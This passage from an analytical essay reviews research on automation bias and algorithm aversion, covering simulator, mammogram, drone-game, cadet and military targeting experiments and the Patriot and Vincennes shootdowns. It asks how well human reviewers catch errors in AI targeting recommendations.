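Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of them. The aided group therefore noticed 59 per cent of the events and the unaided group 97 per cent. (The report's discussion gives 65 per cent for the aided group, which doesn't match its results.) Besides these errors of omission, the aided students made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nine of the 39 students in this analysis followed all six, and only one followed none.

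The aid still improved performance overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 events out of 100, and unaided students to 83.68. Aided students gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. An army that looked only at the total would correctly conclude that the aid helped, but it would miss that the students had become much worse at noticing events by themselves.

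The participants were students earning course credit, and their mistakes could not kill anyone. But checking the aid was far easier than checking a target, because they only had to look at an instrument they knew was accurate, elsewhere on the same screen.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which a co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone, possibly because people often put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. An army that adds a second reviewer may run into the same problem, particularly if both reviewers have other work to do.

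### A mental shortcut or too much trust?

There are two competing explanations for results like these. One is that automation bias is a mental shortcut, with people using the machine's advice instead of looking for information. The other is that people have the information but give the machine's advice too much weight because they overrate the machine. Suppose the photograph of the repairman's shop is on the fourth page of his file. A reviewer who takes the shortcut stops reading before she reaches it, while one who overrates the system studies the photograph but concludes that the software must have information she lacks.

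The simulator results fit the shortcut account better in one respect. The aided students thought the aid's instructions were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. They also knew that the gauges were perfect, so a student who had compared the two would have had no reason to follow the aid, and many of them probably didn't check the gauges.

Students who thought the aid made their responses more accurate made more errors of commission, with a correlation of 0.59 (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Feeling that the aid let them off-load responsibility had a correlation of 0.66 with these errors, which is some support for the idea that people defer to share blame. But Skitka asked about these beliefs after the flights, so students who had followed the aid may have given answers that justified doing so.

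The report's results on perceived reliability are contradictory. In the table of correlations, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, as the trust account predicts. But according to the text, those who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors. Neither version supports a firm conclusion.

The two accounts also overlap, because trust may make people stop looking for contrary evidence. A fair test would put that evidence beside the advice, where nobody could miss it. If errors disappeared, people had been taking a shortcut, but if errors continued, people were overruling what they saw, out of trust or another reason such as fear of blame.

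### What the reviews found

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviewed research from several fields, focusing on software that helps clinicians make decisions. Most studies found that people performed better overall with such software, but researchers often failed to recognise the new errors it introduced. Workload, task complexity and time limits affected how much people over-relied on it.

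In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias overlaps with complacency, the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that seems to work well, and that attention is central to both. People who have several things to do give less attention to whatever the machine appears to be handling. They found the problem in experts as well as beginners, so a reviewer's experience offers little protection against it.

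Competition between tasks does not seem to fully explain automation bias. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, a review of healthcare and other research, Lyell and Coiera (2017) found that the bias also appeared when people had a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify. They concluded that it seems to depend on how much mental work a decision demands, whether that work comes from juggling tasks or from one difficult problem. Judging from phone records whether a man belongs to an armed group is a difficult problem of this kind, so an army might not prevent the bias by giving reviewers nothing else to do.

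Their conclusion is tentative, because studies reported automation bias in very different ways and few tested it against a control group. Experiments on prescribing more directly support the idea that people rely on automation to save effort. People look up fewer references when they have software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, and when the software is wrong, those who spend less time on the references make more errors. But harder cases and interruptions did not increase automation bias in similar experiments, which is hard to reconcile with explanations based on mental load.

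### Chatbots and mammograms

Conti and Romeo (2025), in their review of automation bias with AI, note that the older reviews mostly covered conventional computer aids. A chatbot can also give reasons for its answer. *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied people solving reasoning problems with optional help from an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong.

Participants opened the chat with an AI assistant in more than half the trials of the first experiment, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. When they did, they followed correct advice more than 90 per cent of the time and wrong advice about 80 per cent of the time. People without the assistant got 46 per cent of the answers right, and accuracy rose to 71 per cent when the assistant was right and fell to 31 per cent when it was wrong. Access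 to the assistant also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from ordinary off-loading. As Nave explained to Wharton Executive Education (2026), someone who uses a calculator hands over the arithmetic but still does the reasoning, whereas someone who surrenders adopts the AI's decision as her own without noticing. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes and less likely to question it, which favours the trust account. But participants chose when to ask for help, and many may have done so because they were stuck. A target reviewer gets the software's answer first, whether or not she wants it, and this difference could limit how well the findings apply to her.

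*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which physicians who used an advanced language model for diagnosis showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues measured automation bias in mammogram reading. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

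| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were best at resisting the system's wrong suggestions, yet they still correctly rated fewer than half of the images that came with one. Every reader had the mammogram in front of them, so unopened files can't explain the errors. But reading a mammogram takes skill and effort, and some readers may have looked less carefully after seeing the suggestion. No group saw the system fail at the start, so the experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the errors.

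Rates of deference can be lower in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected the wrong reading in three-quarters of the cases and accepted it in the rest. In 10 per cent of all the cases, the patient received unnecessary drugs.

### The hotline workers who overrode the score

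In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers at a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child would later be taken into care or become the subject of another report. If the estimated risk of being taken into care was in the highest range, the tool labelled the case a "mandatory" investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

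The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros where there should have been records, so some of the scores on the workers' screens were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

The workers took the tool into account but often overrode it. Before it arrived, they investigated 58 per cent of the cases it would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71 per cent of such cases. They still declined to investigate 34 per cent of the cases that the screen showed as mandatory, and 43 per cent when that label was a mistake.

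The hotline workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose score should have been higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others. This suggests that the hotline workers had spotted real problems, rather than disagreeing with a faulty score by chance.

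They could do this because they had heard the call, in which a teacher or neighbour might describe what was currently happening in the home. They could also open the county's records, which still contained the facts that the faulty queries had turned into zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the workers had learned to decide from this material before the tool existed, and wonder whether people hired later would do as well. A reviewer who has only worked from Lavender's lists would be in the same position as those later hires.

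The study was retrospective, so it can't separate the effects of the call, the records and the workers' experience. Its "correct" score is only the score the model should have displayed, which may itself have been wrong for the family. Many of the miscalculated scores were also close to the correct ones.

The main reason for caution in applying the hotline findings to targeting is that a false positive in targeting is a score that is too high. The hotline workers corrected those scores much less clearly than scores that were too low, and mainly at the very top of the scale. They also had a reason to turn reports down, since the agency investigated about 45 per cent of them both before and after the tool arrived, probably because it lacked the resources to investigate more. An officer whose superiors are demanding more targets has an incentive to approve them.

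### When people reject good advice

Algorithm aversion often begins when people see an algorithm make a mistake, and it grows if they see the same mistake repeatedly. De-Arteaga and colleagues review experiments in which people overrode predictions that were highly reliable, or preferred human judgement even when they had clear evidence that the algorithm was better. Having some control over the algorithm's output made them more willing to use it. (Experiments with soldiers and cadets have also found people rejecting good advice.)

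De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the type of task affects whether automation bias or algorithm aversion is more common. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where there is a fact to discover, such as whether an engine is on fire. Aversion has mostly appeared in prediction tasks, such as forecasting sales or judging whether a defendant will turn up in court, where everyone is sometimes wrong.

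A target score concerns a fact, such as whether the repairman belongs to the armed group, but the reviewer may be no more able to check it than a forecast of next year's sales. If the army doesn't investigate whom it has killed, she may also never see the mistakes that would make her trust the software less.

### The Patriot and the Vincennes

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias can weaken a person's ability to control an AI system, even when a human is in the loop. In two military accidents, one crew accepted a wrong classification and another overlooked correct data.

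On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident summary, the Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The classification rules were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those that Iraq might have. The battery sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself as friendly but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had lost power.

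The crew believed the missile was coming for them and had about a minute to decide. Much of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they couldn't see the wider picture of the airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed. Ten days later, Patriot missiles destroyed an American F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile, killing its pilot.

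Trust in the system contributed to the Tornado's loss, but the Patriot crew also had no quick way to check the classification. The low base rate of missiles should have made them doubtful. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the main phase of the war, while Iraq launched nine ballistic-missile attacks. If each of those flights had passed a Patriot battery and the system had mistaken one in 1,000 for a missile, crews would have seen 41 false missiles. A crew that thought it had a minute to live was unlikely to make that calculation, but its commanders could have made it before the war.

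On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that crew members told their captain the aircraft was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, although the ship's data tapes showed it climbing steadily along a commercial route and transmitting a transponder code of the kind that civilian aircraft use. These findings contradict some later accounts, which present the shootdown as another case of trust in a machine and claim that the ship's Aegis combat system identified the airliner as an F-14 and the crew believed it.

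The inquiry offered a likely source for the F-14 identification. An operator had reported a military transponder code, but the tapes did not show the airliner sending one. He may have left his equipment pointed at Bandar Abbas airport, which military aircraft also used, and picked up a signal from one of them on the ground. If so, the equipment read a real signal and he matched it to the wrong aircraft.

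The report that the climbing aircraft was descending is harder to explain. The inquiry thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data to fit what they already believed. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the airliner was in the air for only about seven minutes. The display made the mistake easier because it gave the altitude as a number on a small screen, without showing whether it was rising or falling. To see the climb, an operator had to remember one number and compare it with the next.

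The Vincennes crew seem to have thought that their reports came from Aegis, and nothing in the inquiry suggests that they distrusted it, so algorithm aversion is the wrong term for their error. Time pressure alone doesn't predict whether a crew will wrongly accept a system's output or wrongly disregard it. Both crews expected an attack and had very little time, but the Patriot crew accepted a classification that matched their fears, while the Vincennes crew didn't change course when the correct altitude contradicted theirs.

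## Do soldiers follow wrong advice from an algorithm?

The loss of the Tornado shows that a trained crew can act on a wrong classification, but not how often soldiers do so. To measure that, researchers need to give many people a task with known answers. Several teams have done this with members of the public, cadets and serving personnel, and their results seem to conflict. In one set of experiments, most people gave up their own answer when a robot contradicted it. In another experiment, an algorithm's labels had no measurable effect on participants' decisions to shoot.

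### Trusting a robot that guesses

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, had civilians play the operator of an armed drone. They tested 135 people in a university laboratory and then 423 people online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight greyscale images of places for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to remember which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were.

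A robot then gave its opinion, and the participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot had introduced itself as fallible. Its advice was random, and it contradicted the participant in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. Participants were not told during the game which answers were correct.

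| | Laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference in the online experiment, where people gave way in 68 per cent of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65 per cent with a plain machine that showed its opinion in a text box. If first answers in the laboratory were as accurate in rounds with a disagreement as in other rounds, people abandoned about 72 per cent of their wrong answers but about 53 per cent of their right ones. They were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than from "enemy" to "civilian".

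Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The robot deserved no trust, so this was automation bias by the usual definition. But the participants' behaviour was more reasonable than that suggests, because they were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and in the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Suppose a participant thinks she has a 55 per cent chance of being right and the robot has a 75 per cent chance. When they disagree, she should put the chance that the robot is right at 71 per cent, so it makes sense for her to change her answer.

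She was wrong to believe in the robot without evidence, and 12 rounds gave her little chance to correct that. A person who is right 72 per cent of the time and a robot that is right 90 per cent of the time would disagree in about four rounds out of 12. This robot disagreed in six, but few people would notice the difference while trying to remember symbols. So the experiment mainly measured what people assume about a machine they cannot test. It also had no human adviser for comparison, and people might have deferred just as readily to a confident colleague.

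### Friend or enemy?

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, compared human and machine advisers. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. The Russian and Chinese samples included only city residents. Participants looked at a picture of a military aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or to an adversary.

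After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to answer for each of ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft. They then usually saw a recommendation from either "an AI algorithm" or "a human analyst", and could keep or change their answer. The text described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The recommendation was equally likely to be right or wrong under both descriptions.

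Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they got a recommendation. This rate is not directly comparable with Holbrook and colleagues' much higher figures, because it includes recommendations that agreed with the participant. A recommendation that is right half the time will agree with a two-way answer about half the time, and people rarely change an answer that an adviser has just confirmed. Participants therefore changed their answer in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

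Horowitz and Kahn were most interested in who changed their answer after AI advice. They combined each person's knowledge of AI, experience with it and exposure to it into a single index. In their model, people with the lowest index changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate index and 16 per cent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. However, the estimate for the highest index rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

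A more serious problem is that changing an answer is not an error when the advice is right. A participant who switched only when the recommendation was correct could have a high switching rate and no automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn separately examined whether changes were improvements among participants who had done badly during practice. The share that were improvements rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as participants' AI background increased, so knowledge of AI may have helped weak performers judge when to follow the advice.

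People changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when the text described the adviser as extensively tested, but the reverse was true when it described the adviser as still in training. Participants who had got every practice picture wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who had got every one right.

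### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets by email, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier international survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often participants followed wrong advice by looking only at AI recommendations in the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough of the aircraft for them to check the answer. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and civilians in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Cadets rejected correct advice in 229 trials, about 11 times as often as they followed wrong advice, and civilians did so in 718. These rejections made up about 45 per cent of each group's trials.

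Both percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the 516 and 1,592 trials include those where the advice was right. A statistical model in the same paper uses only the 870 trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI. It estimates that cadets followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, which show the uncertainty from the limited number of trials, are 4.4 to 12.1 for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 for the civilians. The cadets' rate is still less than half the civilians', but both rates are about twice as high as the percentages for all trials.

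The 45 per cent figure is harder to defend. The paper says the AI contradicted the participant's first answer in all of these trials, but there are too many trials for that to be true. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet. The paper reports almost exactly that number. About 258 of those trials should have contained correct advice. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, so they would have agreed with most of that advice from the start and could not have rejected it 229 times. That count apparently includes many cadets who gave the right answer, saw the AI confirm it and kept their answer.

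The table estimates how the cadets' trials would divide if their first answers had been as accurate as in practice.

| What the cadet did | AI was right (about 258 trials) | AI was wrong (about 258 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with the AI | 199 | 59 |
| Disagreed, then changed the answer | 29 | 20 |
| Disagreed and kept the answer | 30 | 179 |

By this estimate, cadets rejected about half the correct advice that contradicted their own answers and followed about a tenth of the wrong advice that did. The real share of correct advice they rejected was probably higher, because the timed pictures were harder than the practice ones and cadets would have started with more wrong answers. It seems likely that cadets rejected good advice more readily than they accepted bad advice, but by a much smaller ratio than 229 to 20.

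It is also doubtful that this was algorithm aversion, because the AI in this test was right only half the time. A cadet who was right 77 per cent of the time would have done better to ignore it, even though that meant rejecting some correct recommendations. Cadets were about as reluctant to change their answers for a human analyst as for the AI, so they may just have trusted their own judgement. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

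The difference between cadets and civilians is more robust, but its cause is uncertain. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than chance, so they had less reason to defend their answers. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, though a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in ways that no adjustment can fully remove. The civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, when people had much less experience with AI chatbots. Kahn and colleagues rightly argue that recognising an aircraft does not depend on the year, but the year may well affect how far a person trusts an AI's opinion.

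West Point may have taught its cadets to be sceptical, or it may admit people who already were. One result fits the training explanation. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one described as still in training, while the description made almost no difference to the young civilians. Paying attention to test records would be a good habit if the army reports them honestly, but it did not help in this experiment because both kinds of adviser were equally unreliable.

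### Approving strikes on a replica system

The largest experimental study with military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They recreated the interface and functions of a real decision-support system for targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study's plan, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, said participants would assess simulated targets using intelligence from either AI or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective, or less because it had limits and it was unclear who would answer for its errors.

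In Shereshevsky's (2026) summary of the results in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated this gap. The paper's abstract, which Schneier on Security reproduces, makes the slightly weaker claim that "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion to the software's information and led to more thoughtful evaluation. According to a reader's summary in the comments there, the added information was three points of source data for each strike.

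This evidence is important because the participants belonged to an armed force that uses such systems, and the screen resembled one of them. It makes it hard to argue that military personnel always prefer information from a machine to information from a person. But neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's summary gives the size of the gap, so they don't show whether the source of the information changed many decisions or only a few.

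Even a large gap in approval rates would not show how carefully people checked, because people can be averse to software and still approve far too many of its recommendations. Suppose participants approved 90 per cent of strikes that a human analyst recommended and 80 per cent of identical strikes that software recommended. They would have shown a clear preference for the human, but if 30 of every 100 software recommendations were wrong, they would still have approved at least ten wrong ones in every 100.

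The source data may have helped participants see which of the software's recommendations were sound, in which case they were right to approve more of them. Or the three extra facts on the screen may have made every recommendation look better supported, and participants would then have approved more wrong strikes too. The gap between the software and the human analysts could also have closed because participants became more critical of the analysts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to include strikes that they knew to be mistaken and count how many of them participants approved with and without the source data.

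According to the reader's summary, approval was also higher among men, conservatives and people who felt more vengeful towards the adversary. If so, some of the variation in approvals came from differences between reviewers, not from the evidence or its source. An army therefore can't assume that a reviewer who approves more often than another trusts the software more.

Paul Lushenko's *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (2025) examines attitudes to such systems in the US military. It uses a conjoint experiment, in which participants judge hypothetical options whose features the researcher varies at random to measure the influence of each. Kahn and colleagues describe his work, including an earlier study of cadets co-written with Robert Sparrow, as finding that some military samples trust AI in theory but are conservative about its appropriate use and oversight. This fits the caution of the Israeli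 participants. But a survey of opinions can't measure how often an officer who sincerely favours strict oversight would still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift.

### When the target is on the screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recorded the shooting decisions of 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team with a remotely controlled weapon. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the team, carrying a rifle or a camera in one series and a gun or a phone in the other. They fired by clicking a mouse. The rules allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

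Some clips had boxes and labels around people and things, like those drawn by object-recognition software. The labels were correct in some of these clips and incorrect in others. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees made the right decision. Dobos and colleagues suggest that people may prefer what they can see for themselves to a machine's description of it. They also note that they had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

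The trainees did not need help in the series with a phone or gun. If the published estimates come from an ordinary logistic model, they imply that trainees decided correctly about 95 per cent of the time in the clearer footage. They badly needed help in the series with a rifle or camera, where the same calculation gives about 93 per cent correct decisions when the stranger carried a rifle but about 29 per cent when he carried a camera. This means that they usually shot a man who posed no threat. Correct labels did not noticeably prevent this, so although the trainees avoided being misled by the software, they also got no benefit from it.

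With only 81 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. For the clearer footage in the rifle-and-camera series, about 70 per cent of decisions were correct on average, and the estimated effect of correct labels was zero. But given the margin of error, correct labels could have moved that rate to anywhere between about 60 and 78 per cent. An eight-percentage-point change in how often gunners shoot the wrong person would matter a great deal to an armed force.

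### Three months with the same adviser

Participants in all these experiments had only just met their adviser. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an assistant for three months. During a course in strategic studies, the assistant helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a realistic command-and-control simulation. The assistant was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21.

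At the end, the cadets chose among five options in a dilemma about a war. The options ranged from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians, with about six million deaths, to sacrificing all the civilians to save all the soldiers, with about four million. Their assistant then recommended in writing that they minimise total deaths, which favoured sacrificing the civilians. About half the cadets changed their answer, whether their assistant was a robot (20 of 41) or a human (10 of 21). The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, 16 of them back to their original choice.

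The dilemma had no correct answer, so this was not automation bias. The result also doesn't show what effect three months of familiarity had, because the study had no group with a new assistant and no group that answered three times without advice. Some people will change an answer simply because they are asked again. It is more useful that the results for the robot and the human were nearly identical. Among people who knew their adviser well, it seems to have made little difference whether that adviser was a robot or a human, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference.

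### Why do the results differ?

The experiments offered people different means of checking the advice, and the researchers counted different things.

| Experiment | What people could check the advice against | What the researchers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues | Their memory of a symbol | Changed answers and accuracy |
| Horowitz and Kahn | A partly hidden aircraft | Changed answers |
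| Kahn and colleagues | The same aircraft, in the easier pictures | Wrong advice followed, correct advice not followed |
| *Black Box Warfare* | The information on the screen | Strikes approved |
| Dobos and colleagues | Live-looking video of the stranger | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Tossell and colleagues | Nothing, as there was no correct answer | Changed answers |

People's ability to check the advice explains much of the pattern. They deferred most when the evidence had vanished from the screen and showed no detectable deference when the stranger was in full view. Horowitz and Kahn's results fit this explanation less well. Their harder pictures completely hid one of the aircraft's three distinguishing features, but people changed their answers only three or four percentage points more often than with the easier pictures. Perhaps the two remaining features let participants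 feel they could still judge for themselves.

Reviewing a target score is more like the task of remembering the symbol than the task of watching the stranger. A reviewer can't see whether a man belongs to an armed group, and if she has only a summary of his phone records, she has little evidence to contradict the software. Kahn and colleagues measured the West Point cadets' low error rate in rounds they chose because the answer was visible, so it would be a mistake to apply that rate to a list like Lavender's, where officers reportedly checked little more than whether each person was male.

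High stakes seem to make people warier of machines in some experiments but not in others. The Israeli participants were warier when many civilians would die, but most of Holbrook and colleagues' participants deferred to the robot even though they had been told that they might kill children. Worry about a terrible mistake can make a person stick with her own answer if she is fairly sure of it, or seek help from the machine if she isn't. The stakes in all of these experiments were imaginary.

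People defer even without time pressure. Participants could think for as long as they liked about the image whose symbol they had to remember, and they deferred more than those who had ten seconds to identify an aircraft. Time may still matter, since the tasks differed in many other ways. Horowitz and Kahn varied the time limit, but they made the pictures harder at the same point in the test, so they could not isolate the effect of time. None of these experiments compared reviewers who had 20 seconds with reviewers who had half an hour for the same file.

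The Australian trainees were warned that the machine might be wrong and ignored the labels, but the warning doesn't fully explain this either. The robot in the drone game also said it could be wrong, and people still followed it.

Whether people answer before or after seeing the advice may matter more. In the drone game and the aircraft test, participants answered first, and a person who has just called an aircraft friendly may not want to change that answer. A target reviewer normally has no earlier answer to defend, because she opens a man's file only after the software has flagged him. These experiments may therefore understate how much she would rely on the score.

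Finally, some findings seem to conflict more than they do because researchers measure reliance differently. "Most people gave way to the machine" and "participants preferred human sources" could both be true of the same people. For example, a participant might give way to software in 60 per cent of disagreements and to a human expert in 70 per cent. Researchers who counted only her changed answers would report overtrust, while those who compared the two advisers would report algorithm aversion. They would need her error rates with both good and bad advice to tell whether her reliance was calibrated.

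### The thousandth review

In the drone, aircraft and gunner experiments, no participant made more than 12 decisions with advice. B., the officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets, checked dozens of names a day. At 50 a day, a reviewer would check 1,000 names in 20 days.

By then her experience of the software's errors would be very different from a participant's. In the drone game and the aircraft test, the advice was wrong half the time. If 90 per cent of a target list is right, a reviewer has a 28 per cent chance of seeing no mistakes in her first 12 names, and about 100 of her first 1,000 will be wrong. She won't learn which ones unless someone investigates afterwards. Earlier research on automation suggests that a long run of good advice makes people check less, so experiments in which half the advice is wrong may overstate how alert reviewers would be in a war.

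But repetition could also make an analyst better at the job. Participants in the aircraft test had five practice pictures, while an analyst with months of experience may recognise how her software usually fails, if she hears about its failures. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County caught faulty scores partly by using what they knew about such cases. A ten-minute experiment can't show whether repetition would make analysts better or worse at the job, and the answer could easily differ between units.

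Short experiments also leave out the influence of the organisation. No superior pressed the participants for more targets, and no standing orders required them to accept the software's answer. Kahn and colleagues note in their conclusion that if an army's procedures require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, harm can follow even if no individual operator is biased. They suggest testing this with teams in a laboratory. The cadets' scepticism might or might not survive such orders.

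The short experiments contradict the assumption, which Shereshevsky finds throughout the legal and ethical literature, that human review of AI recommendations inevitably becomes a rubber stamp. Cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they could check, and Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike recommended by a machine than one recommended by a person. Both results describe people who were rested and free to refuse.

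Testing how well reviewers still catch errors by their thousandth file would require a long exercise with false files hidden among real ones. Suppose 50 reviewers each checked 1,000 files over several weeks, and one file in ten was false. Each reviewer's first 100 files would include 10 false ones, for a total of 500 across the group, and the same would be true of the last 100. If reviewers caught 60 per cent of the false files at the start and 50 per cent at the end, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance. Researchers could also give half the reviewers a daily quota to see whether repetition or pressure reduced the number of errors caught more.

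## Can explanations, delays and training help a reviewer catch errors?

Suppose software recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. If an army attacked them all, 10 per cent of its attacks would be mistakes. A reviewer who catches 20 per cent of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5 per cent of the right ones reduces that share only a little. She approves 935 targets, of which 80, or 8.6 per cent, are wrong. If she caught 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and still rejected 5 per cent of the right ones, she would approve 875 targets, of which 20, or 2.3 per cent, would be wrong.

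A reviewer can also let fewer mistakes through by rejecting more of everything. If 100 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong and she rejects half the list at random, about 50 wrong targets will get through. They will still make up about 10 per cent of her approvals, and she will have rejected about 450 good targets. The share of her approvals that are wrong falls only if she rejects a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones, so making reviewers warier of everything is not enough.

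### A second look at the same screen

A mediocre second check that uses separate evidence can catch more mistakes than a perfect rereading. Suppose the page contains a clue to 60 of the 100 mistakes, such as a photograph of the repairman's shop, but no clue to the other 40. The first reviewer notices 40 of the 60 clues, so 60 mistakes remain. If a second reviewer then reads the same pages perfectly, she finds the other 20 clues, and 40 mistakes remain. If the second check comes instead from an officer who knows the district but never sees the page, and he recognises only half of the 60 remaining mistakes, 30 remain.

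Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) make a similar point in a footnote to *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, an experimental study of AI explanations. A less accurate team member can still be valuable if her errors are independent of the others', because she may notice mistakes that the majority make. However, the evidence has to be separate, unlike the journalist Ahmad Zaidan's watch-list entry and SKYNET score, which could both have resulted from his job.

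### What an explanation can hide

One way software can explain the repairman's score of 83 is by listing its inputs, such as his call records and movements. This might help a reviewer notice that something is missing or out of date. But the list doesn't show how much each item mattered, and ten items may look like strong evidence even if they all come from one phone.

Feature weights show how much each trait raised or lowered the score. If the reviewer sees that SIM-swapping added 30 points, she may ask whether the man's job explains it. But a large weight means only that the trait counted heavily in the software's formula. If the software had learned a spurious link between fighters and a phone company, it would show a large weight for that company too.

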